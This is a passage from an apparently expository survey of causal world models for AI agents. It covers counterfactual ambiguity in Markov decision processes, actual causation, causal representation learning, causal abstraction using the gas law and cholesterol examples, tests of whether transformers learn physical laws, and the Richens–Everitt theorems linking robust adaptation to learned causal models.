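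The machine does not fit this description. If we predict the motor and the light separately from the green button, the model implies that both come on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and that exactly one comes on 32% of the time, but the button never turns on just one of them. The model therefore needs either an arrow between the motor and the light within the time step or the relay as an extra variable, and we cannot tell which from the robot's records.

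### Two models of a coin

A factored model gives probabilities for cases of a certain kind. The robot needs a structural causal model to ask what would have happened in one particular case. In this model, the next state is a function s' = f(s, a, u) of the present state s, the action a and a noise term u. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes the calculation, which takes the same three steps as for the dark lamp. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the observed events do not always determine the noise exactly, so the answer may again be a probability.

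According to *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), one can always find a function and a noise distribution that reproduce the transition probabilities of a given Markov decision process. Unfortunately, there are usually many such pairs, and they can disagree about counterfactuals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves this with a very small example. Let u be a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, and let the action a also be 0 or 1. Consider two models:

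- s' = u
- s' = u XOR a, which is 1 if u and a differ and 0 if they are the same.

In both models, each action leads to s' = 1 half the time, so the transition probabilities are identical. Suppose the agent chose a = 0 and the result was s' = 1. In both models, the coin must have been 1. If the agent had chosen a = 1 instead, the result would still have been 1 in the first model, but it would have been 0 in the second.

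The first model describes a machine that pays out at random whichever button someone presses. The second describes the bet on a coin toss, where the opposite call would have reversed the result.

To see what is missing, think of each value of the noise as a list of the results that every action would have. Here there are four possible lists:

| | Result of a = 0 | Result of a = 1 | Probability if s' = u | Probability if s' = u XOR a |
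|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| List 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| List 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| List 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The agent can take only one action on each toss, so it sees only one entry of a list. It can learn how often each action gives 1, but not how often each pair of results occurs together. The number of possible lists grows quickly with the size of the environment. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) counts |S|ᵏ lists for |S| states and k combinations of state and action, or 20¹⁰⁰ for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

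That work calculates bounds on counterfactual probabilities that hold for every structural model compatible with the process. For the coin, the bounds are useless because any mixture of the two models also fits the data, so the probability that a = 1 would also have given 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds are tighter when outcomes depend less on chance. If each action gives 1 in 90% of cases, both must give 1 in at least 80% of cases. So if a = 0 gave 1, the probability that a = 1 would also have given 1 is at least 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89%. If the present state and action fully determine the next state, the transition model is enough to answer the counterfactual question exactly.

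*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls the choice between such counterfactual models "arbitrary and unfalsifiable", whereas experiments can typically test claims about interventions. This is right if nobody can observe the noise, but a gambler who can see the coin can check whether the payout depends on their call. The coin then becomes part of the state, and the two models give different transition probabilities. Interventional data alone can also answer some counterfactual questions, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) works out which ones.

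An agent that only has to choose its next action does not need to know which coin model is right, because the next toss is independent of the last and both actions succeed half the time. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the agent's choice was to blame for a bad result.

### Graphs that change with the situation

A robot's hand can move a block only while touching it, but a fixed causal graph must include an arrow from the hand to the block because contact is possible. With ten billiard balls, any ball might hit any other, so the graph needs 90 arrows between different balls at each step, although usually no balls are touching.

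One solution is to use a smaller graph for each situation. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) divides the possible states into regions and gives each region a local graph with only the arrows of the full graph that are active there. A region must have some volume, so an instantaneous collision cannot have its own graph in continuous time, but it can in a model with discrete time steps. *CausalXRL* (2026) applies the idea to a strategy game. In one game state, its local model has a chain from the blue side's barracks to blue's ranged units and then to the red side's heavy units, with a number for the strength of each link.

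Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Process Models*, build a system that constructs a new graph at every step, with both objects and forces as nodes. One learned controller selects pairs of objects that interact, and another determines whether the resulting force affects one or both of them. Reinforcement learning trains both controllers to favour arrows that reduce prediction error. When ball 1 hits ball 2, the graph contains arrows from both balls to a force and from the force back to both balls. Ball 3, which is rolling elsewhere, has an arrow only to its own next state.

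A graph of the interactions that occurred is not enough to predict the results of an intervention. If someone lifts ball 1 just before it would hit ball 2, the old graph still contains the collision. Orujlu and colleagues therefore have the controllers select the arrows again at every step after an intervention. They acknowledge that a fixed graph could handle this case if it included every possible collision, but it would be very dense. The general causal knowledge is in the rule that determines when an arrow appears, and each local graph is one result of applying that rule.

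They tested the system in a simulated world where heavier objects can push lighter ones but not the reverse. It generally predicted better than systems with dense connections, especially ten steps ahead. In scenes with three objects, the system found only about 40% of the true arrows, judged against the simulator's record of actual pushes. In steps where a push occurred, about 85% of the arrows it drew pointed correctly from the heavier object to the lighter. When they replaced the learned choice of arrows with a random one, prediction accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points one step ahead and by about 8.5 points ten steps ahead. These figures come from two training runs in one simple environment, but they suggest that a system can predict the next step well with many of its causal arrows wrong or missing.

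### The actual cause of one event

"Obstacles stop blocks from moving" is a general causal claim, while "this obstacle stopped the block" is about the actual cause of one event. An agent may know the general claim without being able to tell which events caused a particular result.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) describes a pusher that moves along a line, two units to the right at each step. The pusher starts at position 49, with a block at 50 and an obstacle behind them at 20, and it pushes the block to 52. The pusher is obviously a cause. But under the existing definitions the paper discusses, the obstacle's position is a cause too, since the block would not have reached 52 if the obstacle had been directly in front of it. By the same reasoning, every movable object in the room is a cause. Philosophers call this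 the Queen of England problem, because if your flowers die when nobody waters them, the Queen's failure to water them counts as a cause.

Chuck and colleagues solve this by dividing the possible states into regions, according to which variables the outcome depends on there. An event X = x is a *functional actual cause* of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
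2. Some other value of X could have led to a different outcome.
3. The actual state lies in a region where the outcome depends only on X.
4. The division into regions has the lowest possible cost, which is the number of states in each region times the number of variables on which the outcome depends there, added up over the regions.

In the paper's smaller example, a mover can be at positions 0 to 3 and an obstacle at positions 0 to 2. The mover advances one position unless the obstacle is directly in front of it. The obstacle blocks the mover in only two of the 12 possible states: when the mover is at 0 and the obstacle at 1, and when the mover is at 1 and the obstacle at 2. Each way of dividing the states into regions is scored by adding up the number of relevant variables in every state, and a lower score is better. The best division that works puts the two blocked states in a region where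 both variables are relevant and the other ten in a region where only the mover's position is, which gives 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14. Treating both variables as relevant everywhere would give 24. The obstacle is therefore an actual cause only in the two states where it blocks the mover.

For larger environments, the method trains two neural networks together. One selects a few variables in each state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. In a simulated pushing task, this method misidentified actual causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best of three rival methods. In a version of the video game Breakout, the figures were 3.6% and 10%. But the method learns from observations and selects variables that suffice for prediction, so it could not determine whether a motor or a light caused an outcome if the two always came on together. The basic definition also treats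 all states as equally likely, so what counts as a cause depends on which states the modeller considers possible.

Judging actual causation requires counterfactual knowledge, because it depends on what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. If the agent chose a = 0 and got s' = 1, its choice was an actual cause of the result in the XOR model but not in the model where s' = u. An agent that knows only the transition probabilities cannot tell whether its action caused the result.

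### Finding variables in images

We have assumed so far that the agent knows what the variables are. But a robot with a camera receives only pixels, and setting one pixel to red is not the same as moving a red block. Causal representation learning is the study of when a learner can recover the underlying variables, and sometimes their causal graph, from such data.

Suppose a red block is at position 3 and a blue block at position 5 on a line. One learner represents the scene by the two positions, (3, 5). Another represents it by their sum and difference, (8, −2). We can convert either pair into the other, so both learners can predict every future image equally well. But the two representations differ in what happens when we change one number and keep the other fixed. Changing the first learner's 5 to 6 moves only the blue block, while changing the second learner's 8 to 10 moves both blocks,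 to 4 and 6.

A model can predict well even if no one can recover causal variables from it. Its internal numbers may mix several variables, and measuring its prediction error does not show whether they do.

Interventions can provide the missing information. If both learners see images from before and after someone moves one block, only one of the first learner's numbers changes, while both of the second's do, which favours the first representation. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results for several kinds of data, including matched images from before and after an intervention, unmatched collections of images under different interventions, and sequences in which the learner knows which variable someone changed.

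Even with such data, the learner cannot recover everything. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states the usual goal as

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)),

where the Z* are the true variables, the Z are the learned ones, π changes their order and each ψⱼ is a function that one can reverse. Each learned number then corresponds to exactly one true variable, but the learner doesn't know its name or its units. For example, the first number might be the blue block's position in inches and the second the red block's position in centimetres, measured from the opposite end of the table. An agent can still use these variables to intervene. A weaker result recovers only groups of variables, such as one group that mixes the red block's position and speed but contains nothing about the blue block.

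When the data are a linear mixture of the true variables, the functions ψⱼ are just changes of scale. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reports that recovery up to relabelling and rescaling is the best possible result without further assumptions about the variables. Whether a learner can achieve it depends on the interventions. In its survey of earlier results for linear mixtures, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) distinguishes the following cases:

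- If the data include interventions that cut each variable off from its causes, one variable at a time, the learner can recover the variables up to order and scale, as well as the whole graph.
- If each intervention changes how one variable responds to its causes without cutting it off, the learner can still recover the graph up to relabelling, but the variables themselves are less certain.
- If interventions of this weaker kind affect several unknown variables at once, the learner can recover each variable only up to a mixture with its direct and indirect causes.

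These theorems concern what unlimited data would determine, so they do not guarantee that a particular neural network trained on a finite set of images will find the variables.

### A definition of a causal world model

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, combine these requirements in one definition. They consider a robot that sees a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. Its causal world model consists of a set of possible observations x, a set of actions a, a set of structured states r, a probability distribution over them and a utility function. The structured state includes the properties of each object, such as its position and speed, and the relations between objects, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. The model predicts the next image in three stages:

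P(x' | x, a) = Σ P(r | x) × P(r' | r, a) × P(x' | r'),

where the sum runs over r and r'. The robot works out the structured state from the image, predicts how the action will change it, and converts the result back into an image.

Many ordinary predictive models have these three stages, so the formula alone does not make a model causal. Kori and Russo add conditions on each part. The middle factor gives the effect of do(a) only if the data are unconfounded. The structured state must include every relevant common cause, unless the image already shows it. Observational data alone may be consistent with several graphs, as with the lamp and the meter.

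The robot can choose good actions without recovering the true state exactly. One model may store the red block in the slot where another stores the blue one, provided that everything else changes to match. The action "push the red block" must then affect the slot that holds the red block, and the utility function must reward the robot for moving the right block. If the parts do not match, the robot may choose badly even though each part is accurate on its own.

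The definition is a framework without a learning algorithm or experiments, and Kori and Russo leave hidden confounders and partial observability to future work. It still shows why success at a task is weak evidence that a system has learned causal variables. Their example is Dreamer, which learns compact internal states from sensory data and chooses actions by simulating their consequences. Dreamer controls agents in many tasks, but its internal states need not correspond to objects or causes.

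## How learned causal variables relate to physical laws

Suppose a robot has learned that pushing a block moves it and that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside. The fundamental laws of physics are stated in terms of particles and fields, not blocks or temperature. If the robot's causal model is right, facts about the particles must make it right. Causal abstraction is the relation between a detailed causal model and a coarser one when the two predict matching effects of interventions.

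### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave an exact condition for this. Call the detailed model L and the coarse model H. A map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, for example by computing a gas's temperature from the velocities of its molecules. A second map, ω, turns each allowed intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an "exact transformation" of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

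τ(P_L(· | do(i))) = P_H(· | do(ω(i))).

The left side gives the probabilities obtained by intervening on the particles, running the detailed model, and then coarse-graining the result. The right side gives those obtained by coarse-graining the intervention and running only the coarse model. When the two always match, someone who cares only about the coarse variables can ignore the particles.

Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements. First, every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that somebody could carry it out. Second, if one detailed intervention adds to another, the coarse versions must be related in the same way. Without the second requirement, leaving the particles alone could count as an intervention on the coarse model.

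### Heating a gas in a rigid box

A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules. If the molecules of a simple gas are evenly spread and move equally in all directions, the pressure on the walls is

P = 2K / 3V,

where K is their total kinetic energy and V is the volume. The temperature T fixes K at (3/2)NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant, so P = NkT/V.

If the gas starts at a pressure of 100 kilopascals and is heated from 300 to 330 kelvin, its molecules can share the extra energy in an enormous number of ways. Nearly all of them raise K by 10% and lead to a pressure of 110 kilopascals. The coarse model multiplies 100 by 330/300 and also gets 110.

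The gas law does not always hold. If every molecule moved parallel to the lid, the pressure on the lid would be zero, but no ordinary heater produces such an arrangement and collisions would soon destroy it. The gas also has no single temperature until the heat has spread. Even then, the formula is slightly wrong because real molecules attract and repel one another. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the gas law as an example of a coarse model that is useful though inexact, and extends the definition of causal abstraction to cover such models.

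The gas law PV = NkT has no causal direction, because it can be solved for any of its variables. Heating a gas in a rigid box raises its pressure, while heating it in a cylinder with a freely sliding piston makes it expand at constant pressure. The causal direction therefore depends on the apparatus as well as the molecules. Some interventions make no sense in either case, and Beckers and colleagues ask what it could mean to change the temperature while keeping both pressure and volume constant. A coarse causal model has to include a list of the interventions it covers.

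### Why "total cholesterol" fails

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total includes LDL cholesterol, which promotes the disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Spirtes and Scheines give a simplified example with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
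| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to "medium" makes the probability of disease 0.1 if we do it by raising HDL and 0.8 if we do it by raising LDL. A coarse model can assign only one probability to this intervention, so it cannot match both. Passive data do not help. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, so the rate of disease among people with a medium total is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61, which matches neither intervention.

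A randomised trial would not expose the problem either. A trial of a drug that raises HDL would give a result of 0.1, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial's data would show that this result depended on the drug. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, real diet experiments reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Total cholesterol now has a well-defined effect on heart disease, but not on a second disease that depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. A coarse variable can therefore have a well-defined effect on one outcome but not on another.

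Total cholesterol is not an *effect* of LDL and HDL in the ordinary sense, because nobody can change the sum while holding both parts fixed. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) handles such cases by adding the definition as a constraint alongside the causal equations. A constraint of this kind also relates a temperature in Fahrenheit to the same temperature in Celsius.

### How strict the definition should be

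Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model. In the second, the variables are unrelated, but the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Each model is an exact transformation of the other, though only the first contains a causal relation. This is possible because the modeller can freely choose ω, which maps interventions in one model to interventions in the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require τ to determine ω. They also require every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state. Finally, intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. This must hold for each setting of the noise terms, so that a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide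 a mismatch.

Even under the stricter definition, whether a coarse model is a valid abstraction depends on which interventions are allowed. Take an object with mass m, velocity v and height h, and describe it coarsely by its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. Setting m, v and h together fixes both energies. Changing the mass alone changes both energies by amounts that depend on v and h, so no intervention on the energies corresponds to it. Beckers and Halpern keep the coarse model by disallowing changes to the mass alone. A robot that could change its own mass by dropping ballast would need different variables.

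An agent's designers usually cannot check every intervention, so they need to estimate how well a coarse model fits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared over thirty ways of scoring a coarse model. It used ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas of interacting particles, a predator–prey population and a computer chip, and paired the correct coarse models with deliberately broken ones. Scores based on prediction or on shared information did not reliably distinguish the correct models from the broken ones.

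The causal abstraction error, the score that passed every test, compares the two routes directly. It draws a random coarse intervention, picks a detailed intervention that would realise it, runs both models and averages the differences between their results. It also disturbs the detailed variables that the coarse model ignores, because changing them should make no difference. About 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken model in most systems, though the gas needed more. Méloux and colleagues built the maps by hand, so their benchmark tests ways of scoring abstractions but does not test whether a learner would find good ones.

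### Locality and finite signal speed

A transition model P(s' | s, a) allows any part of the current state to affect any part of the next. In physics, nothing can have an influence outside its light cone, but light travels 10,000 km between frames at 30 frames per second, so this restriction excludes nothing inside a house. Slower processes give more useful limits, since sound travels about 11 metres per frame in air and most objects move one another only by touching.

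Designers can limit how far influence spreads through a neural network. If each layer computes every square of a grid from its neighbours, influence can travel at most one square per layer. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normally lets every item in its input affect every later one, so it has to learn from data which influences are local. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists sparse interactions as one of the features of the human environment to which human causal thinking is adapted. But sparse interactions need not be local, since a switch may control just one lamp at the far end of the building.

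A model can be right at its own scale even if it lets influences travel faster than physics allows. A push on one end of a one-metre steel rod takes about 0.2 milliseconds to reach the other end. Many simulators treat the rod as perfectly rigid and move both ends at once, so an agent trained in one will learn that the influence is instantaneous. At 30 frames per second, this error makes no difference. In the heat equation, one of the valid coarse models in the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues, warming one point of a bar immediately raises the temperature of every other point, though by extremely small amounts far away.

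Finite signal speed matters when delays are longer than a time step. A radio command takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Suppose a model uses one-minute steps and its state contains only a rover's position and the latest command. The same state and action can then have different results, depending on which commands are already on their way. Adding those commands to the state solves the problem. An agent with enough memory could learn to keep track of them without representing the speed of light.

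### Learning an arrow of time

A transition model runs from earlier to later because its designers train it to predict the next state. If they trained it on reversed recordings of the two colliding balls, it would learn the reversed motion just as easily. The direction therefore comes from the format of the data, and the model does not infer it.

Some reinforcement-learning researchers have instead tried to learn the direction. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Arrow of Time for Problems in Reinforcement Learning*, collect the experience of an agent that acts at random and look for a function h of the state that makes the average of

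h(next state) − h(present state)

as large as possible, with a penalty that stops h from growing without limit. If the agent wanders between two rooms, its moves in one direction cancel its moves in the other, so h has no reason to differ between them. If it sometimes breaks a vase, h becomes higher for the broken vase, because no move in the data mends it. A sudden rise in h therefore marks a step that is hard to undo.

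Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a classifier to tell which of two observations from the same run came first. If the classifier gives both orders about the same probability, the agent can probably get from either observation back to the other. If it gives one order a probability close to 1, something irreversible has probably happened in between. The researchers use these probabilities to steer exploration away from irreversible actions or to block those actions. In a simulated pole-balancing task, an agent learned to keep the pole up with no reward from the task, only a penalty for irreversibility.

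These methods detect asymmetries in data, whatever the cause. The cause is often the increase of entropy, as with the vase, but it can also be a rule of the game, as when an agent in a puzzle can push a box into a corner but cannot pull it out. Initial conditions can also produce an asymmetry. All the planets of the solar system orbit the Sun in the same direction, so a classifier trained on their motion would confidently label a reversed film as backwards, even though Newton's laws allow orbits in both directions. The result also depends on how the agent in the data behaved. If a cleaner tidied the room in every recording, tidy states would come later than untidy ones.

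An agent can use such a signal to avoid breaking vases without knowing where the asymmetry comes from. The signal orders whole states in time, but it isn't a causal graph because it doesn't show which part of one state affected which part of the next.

### Laws or fitted patterns

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer makes the same step from predicting orbits to finding the law that explains them. They simulated solar systems with randomly chosen masses, positions and velocities, and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 observations of the positions of the planets and their sun. The transformer learned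 to predict these sequences accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen.

The researchers then trained the transformer a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it 1% of the true force vectors. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for short formulas that fitted its predictions, the ones they found did not resemble Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems.

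A more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe, does not depend on forces. It measures how a model extrapolates from a few examples:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Invent many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on that state.
3. Adapt the trained model to each dataset separately and record its predictions for new inputs.
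4. Check whether inputs in similar states get related predictions across the datasets, and inputs in different states do not.

The orbit transformer did much worse on this test than a comparison model that had access to the true state. Vafa and colleagues also found that models trained on the board game Othello tended to group boards by their legal next moves rather than by where the pieces were. That grouping suits the training task, which only required predicting legal moves, but two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. Models that did better on the probe also did better when adapted to new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

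The transformer's failure to predict forces may partly reflect its data and training task. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the path reveals its acceleration far better than the force on it. This could explain errors in the overall size of the predicted forces, but not errors that vary along a single orbit, where the planet's mass is constant. The training task also did little to encourage a representation of forces, since Kepler's ellipses predict the positions well enough. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of the language model GPT-2, trained on up to 20 billion tokens. It describes the cause as unclear and looks for it in the transformer's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends towards.

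Video generators show a similar pattern. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained them on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, fell along parabolas or collided without losing energy. A generator had to continue a video from its first few frames. It did this almost perfectly when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range it had trained on, and it improved with more data and a larger network. Outside that range, its errors in speed were about ten times as large, and more data and a larger network didn't fix this. When a generator trained only on slow and fast balls was given a ball of medium speed, it tended to make the ball slow or fast. Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

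The generators did better at recombining familiar parts. In another test, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos of unseen combinations that people judged physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. A robot may need little more than this ability to handle familiar objects in new arrangements, but to throw a ball faster than it ever has before, it needs something closer to the physical law.

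The orbit transformer and the video generators make predictions but never act, so their data contain no interventions of their own. A reinforcement-learning agent that could push a planet would see how the same push affects different orbits, and might need to represent something like force to choose its pushes. The predictors' failures therefore do not show that agents fail to learn laws. But many agents also train their transition models to predict the next observation, and accurate predictions within the training range do not show that a model has learned a general law.

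### Patterns in the world or in the agent's reach

If an agent's coarse variables pass the two-route test, are they objective features of the world, or do they depend on the agent's sensors and actuators? Woodward calls the relevant property conditional irrelevance, meaning that once the coarse variables are fixed, further detail makes no difference to the effect. Temperature has this property for pressure, but total cholesterol lacks it for heart disease, and that difference doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Woodward allows that the details matter in another sense, since the usual equations for flowing liquids would be false if the electromagnetic forces between molecules were different enough.

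Lange and Kording take the opposite view and describe causality as "operational, contextual, and subjective". For them, the question is whether a limited agent benefits from treating its actions as free and their effects as probabilistic, even if the world is deterministic.

One objection to the objective reading is that many sets of variables can meet the interventionist's criteria. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that these criteria can favour descriptions so high-level that they are almost empty. For example, "the gas got into a state that raises pressure" leaves out every irrelevant detail but explains nothing. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, responds by revising the criterion of proportionality, which requires a cause to be described in neither too much nor too little detail.

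The cholesterol example shows what each reading gets right. Suppose two agents can measure only total cholesterol, and all their patients start with low levels of both LDL and HDL. The first agent has a drug that raises LDL, and finds that raising the total increases the probability of heart disease from 0.4 to 0.8. The second has a drug that raises HDL, and finds that raising the total lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1. They use the same variable and draw the same arrow but disagree about whether the effect is harmful. Each model is correct for its own agent's interventions, so what the agents have learned is relative to their actuators. But it is also a fact, independent of both agents, that neither model would remain correct if the drug changed. The gas model would remain correct after a comparable change, since it gives the right pressure whether a flame, an electric current or a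 fan inside the box heated the gas.

One could test this by training agents with different sensors and actuators in the same environment, then checking each agent's model against the other agents' interventions. If the models predict the results correctly and their variables translate into each other, the agents have found patterns that don't depend on their hardware. If each model works only for its own agent's actuators, the relative reading describes the models better. The causal abstraction error could measure the difference, provided that the sampled interventions include ones the agent cannot perform. The orbit transformer and the video generators can't be used for this test because they have no actuators to vary.

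In a partial precedent from climate science, described by Beckers and colleagues, an algorithm searched maps of wind speed and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific for coarse variables. The variables had to be such that setting the wind variable would have a well-defined effect on the temperature variable. One of the resulting temperature states matched El Niño, which climatologists had already defined by the average temperature of a rectangular patch of ocean. This match is some evidence that the pattern is objective. But the algorithm used the same kind of measurements as climatologists, so the match does not show what a learner with other instruments would have found.

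## Whether an agent that adapts must have learned a causal model

An agent could do well without a causal model by memorising which action works in each situation, but this fails when the environment changes in a way that the memorised actions don't cover. Several theorems show that if an agent keeps performing well through enough changes, or reaches enough different goals, its policy must contain a model of its environment.

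The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, which is much weaker than the claim people often take from it, that anything that controls a system well has a model of it. Conant and Ashby counted the deterministic function as a model, but it can be trivial. If the best way to keep a storeroom dry is to leave its window shut in all weathers, a controller that always leaves it shut is an optimal regulator, but it contains no information about the weather.

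To avoid this problem, a theorem has to consider tasks in which the best action changes.

### What the agent must be able to do

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision D, based on some observations, and then receives a utility U. The environment consists of variables with a causal graph, and the list of variables includes every common cause. The agent may see only a few of them, and nobody gives it the graph. The theorems rest on three main assumptions:

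- *The task is unmediated.* The decision affects the utility, but it does not affect any environment variable that the utility depends on. For example, a doctor's diagnosis does not change which disease the patient has. This excludes most reinforcement-learning problems, since the stockroom robot's orders change the stock.
- *The task is domain dependent.* No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment. This excludes the storeroom window.
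- *The agent copes with every local intervention on the environment variables, and with every mixture of them.* A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on the other variables. It can set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount or swap "yes" and "no". In a mixture, each intervention happens with a known probability.

The interventions must be local because choosing other kinds may require already knowing the causal graph. For example, if X causes Y, an intervention that makes X depend on Y would create a loop.

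The agent knows which intervention has taken place and must respond well without further practice. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have received a treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does to the diseases it targets, but cannot experiment on the patients to find out how to adjust. An agent that must work out for itself what has changed faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

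### The three theorems

Write σ for a mixture of local interventions and π_σ for the agent's policy when σ has taken place.

*Theorem 1.* For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies for every σ determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables that matter only because the agent observes them, such as a harmless symptom that indicates a disease. "Almost all" excludes environments with exact numerical coincidences. For example, if X changes how widely Y varies but not Y's average, and expected utility depends only on that average, changing X never changes the best decision.

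*Theorem 2.* If the agent's regret is at most δ under every σ, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ,

|P̂(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ kδ,

where P̂ is the estimate and k depends on the environment. The estimated graph may omit weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

*Theorem 3.* Conversely, anyone with the causal model can compute an optimal policy for every σ and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret is at most proportional to the error.

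The theorems assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained. Earlier results on transferring causal knowledge between environments assumed that a learner's prior knowledge takes the form of a causal graph, so they could not show whether an agent must learn a causal model to adapt.

### How a bet gives away a probability

The proof infers probabilities from the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent cannot see a variable X, which is 0 or 1. It can bet, which pays +1 if X = 1 and −1 if X = 0, or abstain, which pays 0. If p is the probability that X = 1, the bet is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so an optimal agent bets when p is above 1/2. If we see the agent abstain, we know only that p is not above 1/2. To find p itself, we vary a mixture:

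1. Tell the agent that someone will set X to 1 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone.
2. The probability that X = 1 is now q + (1 − q)p.
3. Raise q from zero until the agent starts to bet. At that point the bet is worth nothing, so q + (1 − q)p = 1/2.
4. Solve for p, which gives p = (1/2 − q) / (1 − q).

If the agent starts to bet at q = 0.375, then p = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. (If it bets from the start, we can mix in do(X = 0) instead.)

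The same method reveals the arrows in the causal graph. Suppose there is a second hidden variable, Y, and we repeat the procedure with Y set to 0 and then to 1.

| What happens to Y | Agent starts to bet at | Implied probability that X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | q = 0.375 | 0.2 |
| do(Y = 0) | q = 0.444 | 0.1 |
| do(Y = 1) | q = 0.167 | 0.4 |

Since the switching point moves, Y must affect X. If X affected Y instead, or if the two only had a common cause, setting Y would leave the switching point at 0.375. To find out whether Y is a direct cause, we also hold every other variable fixed. If Y affects X only through a third variable Z, setting Y no longer moves the switching point once Z is fixed.

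We can also work out how often Y = 1 from the agent's bets on X, even though it has never bet on Y. If X and Y have no common cause and y is the probability that Y = 1, then 0.2 = 0.1(1 − y) + 0.4y, so y = 1/3. The full proof similarly works backwards from the utility, first to its direct causes and then to their causes. This method cannot find an arrow from X to a variable that does not affect the utility.

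An imperfect agent may not switch at exactly the optimal point. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may start to bet anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, and our estimate of p could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.24. Halving the regret roughly halves this range. We could miss an arrow that changed the probability of X by only 0.02.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions. The method still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, whereas guessing would be right half the time. Richens and Everitt suggest it could be useful when doctors can cure two diseases but cannot observe them directly. A researcher could watch how a doctor's use of painkillers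 changes after each cure to work out whether one disease causes the other.

The simulation tests only the extraction method. Its agents learned nothing, because the program computed their optimal decisions from the true environment and then added random mistakes within the permitted regret.

### When the decision changes the environment

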